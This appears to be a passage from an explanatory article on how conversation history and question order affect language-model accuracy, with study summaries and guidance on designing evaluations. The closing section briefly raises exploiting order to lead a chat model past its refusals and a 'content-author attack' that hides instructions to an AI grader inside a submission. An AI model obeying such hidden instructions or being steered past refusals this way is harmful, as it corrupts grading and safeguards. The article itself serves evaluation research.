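Hankache and colleagues read a selection of the replies and named formatting as the main cause of the low scores. In some replies the model chose the right option but wrote it in a format the program couldn't extract, such as the typesetting language LaTeX. Every earlier answer in the history was in the required format, so the models weren't copying the wrong format from there. The researchers had expected those earlier answers to serve as examples and keep the format stable.

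The subject of the earlier questions also affected accuracy. With the instructions only at the start, the six models averaged 37.9% after science questions and 27.6% after questions on other subjects. Both histories were equally long, so length can't explain the gap. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the instructions (44.1% and 43.4%), so the change of subject seems mainly to have made models stop following the answer format.

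With repeated instructions, the average loss was two or three points, and scores often varied that much between runs. Ordinary chat lowered all six scores, by an average of nearly five points. Lost instructions are a less likely cause of that drop, because the instructions came right before the question. But the study didn't test an equally long history without a conversation in it, so length alone could explain the loss.

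### Six turns of a different task

Researchers had already tested whether changing tasks hurts accuracy in much shorter conversations. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four models six turns of one task, with correct answers filled in, and then asked a question from a different task. The table shows how much this history changed accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions, as a percentage of each model's accuracy without it.

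| Six earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | +16 | 0 | −1 | +33 |
| Summarising texts | −10 | −8 | −19 | −23 |
| Questions about tweets | −14 | −8 | −12 | −8 |
| Judging film reviews | +2 | −9 | −13 | +12 |

Most changes of task lowered accuracy, but some of the differences are no larger than their margins of error, and Mistral's accuracy rose after film reviews. When the final question was a film review, 11 of the 12 changes of task moved accuracy by less than 3%. Gupta and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the losses and how different the two tasks were.

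They also measured how far the history pushed a model away from the reply it would have given alone:

sensitivity = average of ln[P(reply | question alone) ÷ P(reply | question, history)]

Sensitivity measures how much the conversation history lowers the probability of the reply the model would most likely give without it. If that probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the sensitivity is ln 2, or about 0.7. After six algebra questions, Llama's sensitivity was 31.5, so its usual reply had become tens of trillions of times less likely. Llama's accuracy barely changed, though. The measure depends on the exact text of the reply, so the model was probably giving similar answers in a different form.

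In both studies the final question was the same with and without the history. Records of real conversations don't allow that comparison. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses series of medical questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so this fall alone is not evidence of carryover.

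### The same task, whole or in pieces

Users often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits up complete instructions from existing tests to measure how this affects models. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then mentions his sister, the hourly rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

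The study covered 15 models and six kinds of task, with 90 to 120 instructions for each kind of task. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers also put all the pieces into a single message as a list to check whether splitting and rewording the instruction had lost any information. GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100, show the typical pattern.

| Task | Whole instruction | Pieces listed in one message | One piece per turn |
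|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time. Models lost an average of 39% of their original score this way, but only about 5% when the pieces came in a single list, so rewording explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. The scoring even favoured the split version, because a model could try an answer at each turn and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt.

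Rewording may matter more when a model has to look things up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question changed which documents a search system retrieved, even when the meaning stayed the same. Models in that study also lost accuracy in conversation when they did not search.

### Lower ability or lower reliability?

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each form to see whether the models had become less able or just less consistent. They defined a model's ability on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, which is close to its best result, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model always solves nine of ten problems and never solves the tenth, so its average is 90%. Its average would fall to 60% if it lost the ability to solve three of those nine. It would also fall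 to about 60% if the model could still solve all nine but solved each only six or seven times in ten, which is a loss of reliability.

When the information came in pieces, ability fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's 90th-percentile score fell from 82 to 71, while its 10th-percentile score fell from 68 to 24. Even with deliberate randomness in word choice switched off for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still had a gap of about 30 points between the two percentiles, because a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

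The split between ability and reliability depends partly on how they are defined, though. Most of the tasks are marked either right or wrong, and with the usual way of calculating percentiles, two successes in ten are enough for a 90th-percentile score of 100. A model whose success rate on a problem dropped from ten in ten to two in ten would therefore show no loss of ability by this measure. The results show that a failed conversation is often worth restarting, but they are weaker evidence that the models' ability was nearly intact.

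### Why this is not a pure test of question order

Giving a task in pieces changes when the model gets the information as well as what is in its history. The last snowball message, about the melting, isn't a question, so it has no isolated baseline. After the first four messages, "three hours" is the right answer given what the user has said so far. The melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, which leaves a net 12 an hour and changes the right answer to five hours. The model has to revise a reasonable answer, whereas the checker who reaches *seperate* after ten correct words only has to judge a new item.

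Testing the effect of order would require giving the same pieces in several sequences and comparing the final answers. The researchers shuffled the pieces within a single message, but only to screen out instructions that no longer made sense.

Taking several turns is not enough by itself to cause the loss. Laban and colleagues also had two models translate a ten-sentence document from German, giving them two more sentences at each turn. Neither model did clearly worse than when it got the whole document at once. New sentences don't change the translation of the old ones much, so the models could add to what they had written. In another experiment, which used complex instructions, splitting the information into just two pieces made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini much less reliable.

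Another condition comes close to isolating the effect of history. After all the pieces had arrived, the user restated them in one list, told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and asked it to try again. GPT-4o averaged 76.6 on four of the tasks after this recap, compared with 59.1 without it and 90.9 when the list was the only message. The latest message contained all the information both after the recap and when the list came alone, so something in the earlier conversation must have caused the remaining gap of 14 points, whether the user's messages, the model's replies or the added length.

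The model's own earlier replies are a plausible cause of the lost accuracy. On the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answering too early may introduce wrong assumptions that the model then keeps. But the two groups contain different problems and conversations, and a model may answer early on the problems it misunderstands.

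### Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged"

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of the models' replies by taking them out. They used the same six kinds of task and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. With the replies in place, all five models still lost accuracy when the task came in pieces, by between 0.137 and 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The model wrote a new final answer from this edited history.

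Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 is statistically significant (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041), but it recovers only about a seventh of the average loss from giving the task in pieces.

The average change is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. Scores rose by 0.223 on calls to software tools. They fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because a draft program is useful when the user adds another requirement. DeepSeek V3.2's average fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved. On tasks marked right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes (51%), and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures (15%).

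The 0.027 is therefore the net effect of removing both the harm and the help that came from the model's replies, and the harm from bad replies could be considerably larger. The edit can also do harm itself, because the simulated user wrote its messages in response to the model's replies. An answer to a clarifying question may make little sense once "Acknowledged" has replaced the question.

Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the input. To check whether this explained the gain, Li and colleagues compared two replacements on a smaller set of 264 conversations, selected before they knew the results. A single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the length of the original reply raised them by 0.068. Shorter input therefore does not explain the gain, although a reply that repeats one word hundreds of times is unusual in a conversation. The gains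 were larger than in the full set, but the difference may be chance because this sample was small.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had earlier found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that removing the model's replies partly restored accuracy on the maths problems. In some of the cases this fixed, the model had invented a detail at an early turn and kept using it. In one real chat, a user asked for code that used one method of mapping data, then asked for a different method. The model copied a setting that was correct in the first program into the second, where it caused a bug.

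### One reply at a time

Li and colleagues also tested which replies mattered. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the whole instruction at once. In each one, they replaced a single earlier reply with "Acknowledged", left everything before it unchanged and had the model generate all its later replies again. They repeated this with different replies, starting from the original conversation each time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Among the 157 conversations that the researchers marked right or wrong, 48% had at least one replacement that turned failure into success.

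These percentages sound as if half of all failures hang on one bad reply, but each conversation had about six chances to improve. If a new attempt succeeds by luck with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in six independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶

With *p* = 0.1, the formula gives 47%, close to the observed 48%. That much luck is plausible because the researchers picked conversations that had failed although the model could solve the problem, and each replacement made the model write several new replies, any of which could have gone better. The attempts in one conversation aren't independent, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

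Li and colleagues didn't rerun the unedited conversations from the same points, the same number of times, for comparison. They did repeat 60 of the edited versions, choosing the replacement with the largest effect in each conversation, and in 43 of them all three runs gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged). Some of the effects are therefore probably real, but the repeats don't show how often the unedited conversation would have succeeded on a second try. The average gain of 0.027 from replacing all the replies doesn't have this weakness. It covers successful conversations as well as failed ones, so lucky and unlucky changes should roughly cancel out.

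### Do most errors come from earlier replies?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, attribute a much higher share of errors in such conversations, 70% to 90%, to the model's earlier replies. They call the tendency to stick to earlier reasoning *contextual inertia*.

Their figure comes from a different method. The researchers collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer, using problems the model usually solved when given all the information at once. They asked GPT-4o to label the cause of each failure. Two of the three labels were for failures caused by earlier replies, which either contained an error or were misleading, and the third was for a new mistake in the last turn. GPT-4o assigned the labels from the transcripts, and nobody tested whether removing the suspect reply changed the answer. When information arrives in pieces, nearly every early answer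 is wrong or incomplete, so a labeller looking for an earlier error will usually find one.

The two studies also count different things. Chen and colleagues looked only at failures, so replies that helped a model succeed couldn't affect their figure. Li and colleagues' closest figure is that 51% of failures became successes without the earlier replies, but some of those would have succeeded on any second attempt. Earlier replies probably contribute to many failures, but the 70% to 90% figure doesn't measure how much of the lost accuracy removing them would restore.

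Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer resembled the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and it was about the same in conversations that ended well as in those that ended badly. They conclude that models follow their earlier reasoning whether or not it is sound. But two attempts at the same problem will inevitably resemble each other to some extent.

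Huang and colleagues also used a language model as a labeller, on 150 real conversations. It labelled 14% of 729 GPT-5.2 replies as containing harmful carryover. When they replaced the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or code of the same length, all 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. But the labeller's task was to identify material carried over from earlier replies, and it could hardly find any after the replacement.

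A stronger test keeps the final question fixed and changes only whether the old answer still applies. Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When History Helps and Hurts*, did this with 13 recent models that can process images, video or sound. The user asks a question about one clip, and later asks the model to answer it again for a new clip. The correct answer is the same for both clips in half of the conversations and different in the other half. The conversations are matched in pairs, one of each kind, with the same final request, new clip and correct final answer.

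In conversations with five clips, the median model was right 79.5% of the time when the old answer still held and 48.5% when it was out of date. Length and difficulty can't explain this gap. Part of it could come from models repeating their old answer, which is right whenever that answer still holds. The size of the gap isn't necessarily typical, because Sun and colleagues developed the test partly to produce measurable effects of conversation history. StepAudio 3, an audio model, still scored 99% when the answer had changed.

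### Training models to revise their answers

If a model can solve a problem given all at once, its own answer in that setting can serve as a guide. Chen and colleagues used this idea in a training method they call reinforcement learning with *single-turn anchors*. They selected conversations in which the model did worse than it did with the full problem in one message. The model then practised writing the final reply, and each attempt earned a reward:

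reward = correctness + *α* × anchor

Correctness is 1 or 0. The anchor is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) that the original model would give the same reply if it had seen the whole problem in one message, without the conversation. A reply that depends on an outdated assumption should have a low anchor and so score lower. The constant *α* is small, so a correct answer always counts as better than average.

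The training used only maths problems. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the information came in pieces, for this training and for ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness.

| Model | Maths, before | Maths, ordinary | Maths, anchors | Code, before | Code, ordinary | Code, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 25.6 |
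| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 37.0 | 47.2 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.5 |

Ordinary training produced between half and three-quarters of the gain on maths, and the anchor added another four to eight points. The models also improved on code, which suggests that they learned something more general than how to solve these maths problems. After training, their final answers resembled the previous reply less often in conversations that had originally gone wrong.

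In a second kind of conversation, the user began with some wrong numbers and corrected them one by one. The anchor improved on ordinary training by at most two points there, and Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse with it, even though sticking to old reasoning should do the most harm in such conversations. All the models in the experiment were small, so the benefit for leading models is unknown.

Another approach is to stop the model from relying on the transcript. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running summary of what the user had told them. The training again used only school maths, but accuracy in conversation also improved on harder maths and on questions about long documents. Even when given the full history, the trained models beat models that had always worked from it, so a shorter input can't be the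 only reason for the improvement.

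## Designing an evaluation that controls or measures order

How a test should treat earlier questions depends on its purpose. If a publisher wants to know how well a model recognises misspelt words on their own, each word needs a new session, with any memory between conversations switched off. If editors will give the model many words in one session, the publisher needs scores from sessions like that, with the model's own answers left in the history. Comparing these scores with those from single-word sessions shows how much the history affected the answers. Someone looking for weaknesses would build a difficult history, such as fifty correctly spelt words followed by the misspelling *seperate*.

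A test that measures the effect of order and a test that measures overall accuracy can't replace each other. Suppose a run of ten correct words lowers accuracy on a misspelt word by 18 percentage points, but only 2% of the words that editors check are misspelt and follow such a run. The runs then lower overall accuracy by 0.02 × 18, or about 0.4 percentage points, which the publisher might never notice.

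### Four histories for one item

The difference in accuracy between a long session and a new one combines the effects of several causes. Two further conditions help to separate these effects. The table extends the hypothetical example of *seperate*, in which accuracy fell from 98% to 80%.

| Condition | History before *seperate* | Correct | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | none | 98% | |
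| Filler | ten exchanges on other subjects | 96% | −2 points |
| Mixed | ten spelling questions, half with the answer "yes" | 95% | −1 point |
| Run | ten spelling questions, all with the answer "yes" | 80% | −15 points |

The drop from "alone" to "filler" is the effect of having any earlier conversation of that length. The change from "filler" to "mixed" adds the effect of earlier spelling questions, which may teach the model the answer format or a standard of judgement. The change from "mixed" to "run" adds the effect of all the answers being the same. The three changes add up to the full 18 points, most of which come from the run in this example.

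The comparison works only if the three histories have the same number of turns and about the same number of tokens. Repeating the instructions just before the probe item in all four conditions keeps a forgotten answer format from being mistaken for a change of judgement. Half of the mixed histories should end on "yes" and half on "no", in case the most recent answer has more influence than the earlier ones.

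Even then, the run contains both ten yeses and ten correctly spelt words, and these may push the next answer in opposite directions, as happened in the experiment on refund requests. An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the ten words and changing or removing the answers. That means writing the history by hand, as in the running-sum test with planted errors. Handwritten histories are useful for finding causes because every model gets the same one, but they are less useful for predicting ordinary use because they may include answers the model would never have given.

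### Probes that fit the pattern and probes that break it

Water-jar problem 8 was a probe that broke the pattern, because the practised method failed on it. A test also needs probes that fit the pattern, such as a correctly spelt word after ten correct ones. Let *F* be the change in accuracy on probes that fit, compared with the isolated baseline, and *B* the change on probes that break the pattern. Then

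general change = (*F* + *B*) ÷ 2

pull towards the pattern = (*F* − *B*) ÷ 2

If a run makes "yes" 10 points more common on every word, *F* is +10 and *B* is −10, so the general change is zero and the pull is 10 points. If the history only makes the model worse at spelling, *F* and *B* are both negative and the pull is close to zero.

These formulas help interpret a result from Temkit's study of yes-or-no verdicts. When most of the history's answers matched the right answer to the test item, that answer became 5.5 points more common than in new sessions. When most of them were wrong for the test item, the wrong answer became 11.6 points less common. Accuracy therefore rose in both cases, if "yes" counts as right for borderline items, as it did in the study, although Temkit describes the first case as assimilation and the second as resistance. The formulas give a general change of about +8.6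 points and a pull of −3 points, so the models mostly got better at matching the answer key, with a little contrast.

A new test should also vary the length of the run and how similar its items are to the probe. It should include some very short runs, because Temkit's shortest histories had five turns and we can't tell from them whether the effect appears sooner. It should also compare near-copies of the probe with ordinary items of the same kind, because that difference seemed to reverse the overall effect in the refund experiment.

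Every reply should get two marks, one for whether the program could read it and one for whether the judgement was right. In Temkit's data, the program could not read 9.7% of the replies in new sessions and 6.3% to 7.4% of those after a history, so leaving out unreadable replies removes a larger share from new sessions. An earlier version of the program was also better at recognising "no" than "yes", and correcting this raised the estimated effect from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations on the same replies. A person who doesn't know which condition each reply came from can read the ones the program rejected. If there are too many to read, counting them all as right and then all as wrong gives the range of possible results.

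### Balancing the order

When a test must put many items in one session, the simplest precaution is to shuffle them separately for each session. Over many sessions, every item then appears about equally often in each position and after each of the other items. With only a few sessions, chance can leave large imbalances, so a planned set of orders works better.

A *Latin square* is a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. If each row is a session, every item appears once in each position. The obvious way to make one is to rotate a list:

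1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2, 4-1-2-3

This balances position but not carryover, because item 2 comes directly after item 1 in three of the four sessions and never directly after item 3 or 4. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to balance both. For four items, one such design is

1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1, 4-1-3-2

Every item still appears once in each position, and now every item directly follows every other item exactly once. In the first row, counting upward and returning to 1 after 4, it is one step from 1 to 2, two from 2 to 4, and three from 4 to 3. Each later row adds 1 to every number in the row above, with 4 becoming 1, so the step sizes stay the same but start from different items. Across the four rows, each step size therefore occurs once from every item, which covers all twelve ordered pairs.

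The design needs *n* orders if the number of items, *n*, is even, and 2*n* if it is odd. Sailer, in *williams*, documents a free program that produces these orders. The experimenter should still number the items at random. Richardson, in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with the similar advice to choose the square itself at random from those that fit the study.

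The design balances only which item comes immediately before each item. In the four orders above, item 3 never comes exactly two places after item 1, so the design can't fully separate influences that last for two turns. Williams also described larger designs that balance any number of earlier items, with *n*(*n* − 1) orders when *n* is a prime or a power of a prime. Four items would need twelve orders. But these designs assume that each earlier item adds its own effect regardless of the others. Ten yeses in a row may have an effect that none of them would have separately, so a study of runs has to build them into its orders.

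The total number of questions also grows quickly, since a hundred items would need a hundred sessions of a hundred questions each. It is often more practical to let the numbers stand for kinds of item, such as clearly correct, clearly misspelt and doubtful words, and to draw different words of each kind for every session.

Balancing the order spreads carryover evenly but doesn't remove it. If nearly every preceding word makes the model more likely to accept *seperate*, its average accuracy on that word across all orders will still be lower than when the word is tested alone.

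### Is the difference larger than chance?

Imagine a test in which a model answers 200 probes once alone and once after a run.

| | Right after the run | Wrong after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 160 | 20 |
| Wrong alone | 8 | 12 |

Accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. The 172 probes whose result didn't change have no effect on the size of that fall, which comes from the 20 losses and 8 gains:

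net loss = (20 − 8) ÷ 200 = 6 points

With *b* losses, *c* gains and *n* probes, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(28 − 0.72) ÷ 200 = 2.6 points

The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 1 to 11 points. The run probably lowered accuracy, but the true loss could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated 90% and 84% as results from different sets of words would get an interval of about −1 to 13 points, which includes zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this kind of gain in precision "free" because pairing needs no extra data.

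Calculating the sample size in advance would probably have led to a larger test. If 14% of results change and the true net loss is 6 points, detecting that loss four times out of five takes about 300 probes. Detecting a true loss of 3 points equally often would take about 1,200.

Asking each question several times in each condition also helps by averaging out the chance variation in a model's answers. In an example by Miller, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variance from answers and from the choice of questions for many pairs of models, and found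 that the variance from answers was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference needed for statistical significance was about 11 points without pairing or repeats and 2 to 4 points with both. Comparisons between two histories given to the same model should benefit in the same way.

Miller advises against removing the variation by setting the model's *temperature* (which controls the randomness of its word choice) to zero, unless the purpose is to study the model at that setting. At zero temperature, a model gives its most probable answer almost every time. If earlier questions lower the chance of a right answer from 90% to 60%, the right answer is still the most probable, and the test shows no effect. If they lower it from 51% to 49%, the test shows a complete reversal. When the answer is a single word, reading its probability directly avoids both problems.

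### Answers that belong together

The interval of 1 to 11 points is valid only if the 200 probes are independent, but answers are often related. Ten answers to the same question resemble each other more than answers to ten different questions do, and probes in the same session share a history. Treating related answers as independent makes the interval too narrow. In Miller's example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

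If each group has *m* answers, and *ρ* measures how alike they are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If the 200 probes came from 20 sessions of ten, a *ρ* of just 0.1 would multiply the variance by 1.9 and the width of the interval by about 1.4, so the interval would run from −1 to 13 points. One way to avoid this is to save a session, copy it and ask one probe in each copy, so that no probe affects another. The test should still use several different sequences of words, because ten particular words might have an effect of their own.

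The usual method for existing data is to redraw whole groups at random many times and measure how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a programming library for comparing models, does this for repeated answers to the same question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each question in six different wordings and redrew whole questions, so that 180 prompts counted as 30 independent units. The choice of method can change a conclusion. For forum comments, an ordinary test of Temkit's results gave odds below one in ten million that such a large effect would arise by chance. When Temkit redrew whole comments, of which there were only 21, the interval for the effect just included zero.

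### Counting answers that would have changed anyway

In the example with 200 probes, 28 results changed between the two conditions. Some of them would also have changed between two new sessions. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should show no difference on average, though individual answers will still differ. Kaplan cites two such comparisons from earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the model's answers differed from its earlier ones 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

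To use this for order effects, ask every probe twice alone and twice after the run, with separate sessions each time. The share of results that change between the two isolated answers is the *repeat-baseline flip rate*. Let *p* be a probe's chance of a right answer alone and *q* its chance after the run. Then, on average,

flip rate between conditions − mean of the two repeat flip rates = average of (*p* − *q*)²

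Suppose the repeat flip rates are 5% alone and 7% after the run, an average of 6%. The flip rate between conditions was 14%, which is 8 percentage points higher. The square root of 0.08 is about 0.28, so the run changed a probe's chance of a right answer by a root-mean-square of about 28 points, far more than the net loss of 6 points. Either the run had a large effect on a few words, or it helped with some and harmed others.

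### When batching saves enough to be worthwhile

Giving each item its own session uses more input tokens than putting all the items in one prompt, because the instructions have to be repeated for every item. If the instructions take 500 tokens and each text takes 100, classifying 100 texts in separate sessions takes 60,000 input tokens, while classifying them in one prompt takes 10,500. A turn-by-turn conversation takes about 555,000 because the history is resent at every turn, although storing intermediate results reduces the computation needed for the repeated part.

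Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested whether classifying items in batches harms accuracy. Eight models classified 3,962 tweets about content moderation on four variables, such as whether a tweet was relevant, in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six of the eight lost less than two points of accuracy in batches of 100, while token costs fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, and many of their replies were unreadable. On one variable, the tweet's topic, several models did better in large batches, perhaps because seeing many tweets helped them judge the boundaries between categories.

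Pipal and colleagues also asked for up to 25 judgements about each tweet at once. With 25, seven models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points and GPT-5 nano lost 15.5. The loss disappeared when the researchers replaced the extra questions with background text of the same length, as in the filler condition. This showed that the loss came from the number of judgements rather than the length of the instructions.

These results support batching simple classifications, but they don't show that order is harmless. The researchers shuffled the tweets once and used the same order throughout, so each tweet appeared near much the same tweets every time. Average accuracy can also hide shifts in opposite directions. Pipal and colleagues point out that the loss is smaller than the disagreement between their human coders (6% to 21%), but even a small error can mislead if it is systematic. If tweets are in date order,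 for example, carryover could create a false trend over time. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn that errors related to the variables under study can bias a conclusion however high the average accuracy is.

Camuffo and colleagues also compared joint and separate questions. Four models scored one description of a new company from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team and its finances. They scored it 30 times with a separate prompt for each criterion, 30 times with all ten in one prompt, and another 30 times with the ten in a different order. The table shows the number of criteria whose average score changed significantly and the mean distance between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published results.

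| Model | Changed, joint against separate | Mean distance | Changed by new order | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 of 10 | 4.3 points | 5 of 10 | 1.9 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 of 10 | 5.0 points | 4 of 10 | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 6.4 points | 10 of 10 | 6.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 10 | 3.5 points | 10 of 10 | 6.9 points |

Chance alone would produce about two significant results in each set of 40 comparisons, not 31 and 29. The distances are somewhat inflated, because even two sets of scores from the same condition would not match exactly. The larger limitation is that all the scores concern one company. Thirty repeats reliably measure how the models treated that description, but not how much the effect varies between descriptions. There was also no correct score, so the experiment can't show whether joint or separate questions gave the better answer.

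The two studies are compatible. A shift of four points on a scale of 100 may leave a tweet in the same category, but it could change which of two similar companies ranks higher. A sensible first step is to run a few hundred items both in new sessions and in batches. If accuracy and the balance of answers hardly differ, the remaining items can go in shuffled batches. Temkit suggests keeping new sessions for items on which the model's probabilities show uncertainty, since those are most open to influence.

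### Lessons from school tests

In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks the performance of American schoolchildren, appeared to show a sharp fall in reading ability. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports a decline among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. A later analysis, described by Education Week (1990), concluded that much of the decline probably came from asking old questions in a new context. Its advice was, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". Likewise, if the items, their order or the batch size change between tests of an old model and a new one, the scores don't show which model is better.

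PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, gives each student a booklet with only some of the questions. In 2000, average scores differed between booklets by up to a quarter of a standard deviation, and students scored lower on most groups of questions when those groups came later in the booklet. From 2003, the organisers used 13 booklets, each with four of 13 groups of questions, so that every group appeared once in each of the four positions and every pair of groups appeared together in one booklet.

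Frey and Bernhardt (2012), in *On the importance of using balanced booklet designs in PISA*, tested how much balance matters by removing two booklets with reading questions at the end from the results of 39,573 German students. The average reading score rose by about six points on a scale with a standard deviation of 100, although no student's answers had changed. Scores for students from immigrant families also rose, and the gap between boys and girls changed by different amounts in different states. The researchers chose these booklets to make the effect large, so a typical imbalance would probably matter less. They also stress that a balanced design only averages position and carryover effects. The PISA design doesn't balance which group of questions comes first within a pair, because each pair appears together only once.

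A total score can hide position effects. Hamamoto Filho, Bremers and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fatigue and Item Order On Students' Performance*, gave 3,985 Brazilian medical students the same 120 questions in forward or reverse order. Each group tended to do better on the questions it answered early, but their total scores were the same.

Reversing a test changes both the position of each question and everything that comes before it, so comparing the two versions can't separate tiredness from carryover. But the middle questions come at almost the same point in both versions, so if position affected all questions equally, the advantage should switch from one group to the other around question 60. In fitted trend lines, the switch came at question 49 for first-year students and at 82 for sixth-years. Some questions may be more sensitive to position than others, or earlier questions may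 have helped with later ones, as Hamamoto Filho and colleagues suggest.

Questions differ in how much their position affects accuracy. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a study of an American graduate admissions test in which moving a question later lowered the share of correct answers by as much as 17 percentage points for some questions and raised it by up to 3 for others. Subtracting a fixed amount for each position would therefore correct some questions too much and others too little.

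Averages across groups can mislead in the same way. OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles*, which covers the 2025 test, reports that the order of subjects has little effect on average. Yet students in Chinese Taipei scored higher in reading after a mathematics test than after one on digital learning, while the reverse was true in Finland. A small average effect across a dozen language models could hide large effects in opposite directions, so an evaluation needs to show results for each model.

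### What to report

To repeat the sessions, a reader needs to know the exact model version and date, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning setting, and whether the software shortened the history or carried over notes from other conversations. The reasoning setting matters because an order effect might appear only when the model reasons before answering, or only when it doesn't. Kaplan found a similar difference after training a model on harmful advice. The model's answers looked almost unaffected when it reasoned first, but became steadily worse with more harmful training when it didn't.

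Experimenters should report how many items each session contained, how they chose the order, and whether they or the model wrote the earlier answers. For batched work, Pipal and colleagues want researchers to report the batch size and the number of judgements per item alongside the model's name. Camuffo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to combine repeated answers, and keeping a set of test items to rerun whenever the model version changes.

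The results should include:

- accuracy in all four conditions, with separate figures for probes that fit the pattern and probes that break it
- the share of unreadable replies in each condition
- the numbers of right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right, next to the repeat-baseline flip rate
- a paired interval that allows for groups, with the numbers of items, sessions and repeats

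If the test finds no effect, the report should also give the largest effect in its confidence interval. For example, if 14 of 200 probes go from right to wrong and 14 go from wrong to right, the net change is zero, but the interval still includes a loss of about five percentage points.

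## Whether someone can exploit question order on purpose

Someone might use question order to get a better mark for one submission among many, to raise or lower a model's score in a published evaluation, or to lead a chat model to an answer it would refuse to give in a new session. The first two require some influence over the list of items, but any chat model user can choose which messages to send and in what order.

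### Changing a mark in a batch

To exploit question order, someone has to influence what surrounds their submission. An employee who arranges the batches could do this, and someone who sends in many submissions, or who knows that the system takes them in order of arrival, might be able to as well. An exam candidate normally controls only their own answer. The candidate could hide instructions to the grader inside it, which *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) calls a content-author attack, but that doesn't depend on the order of the submissions.

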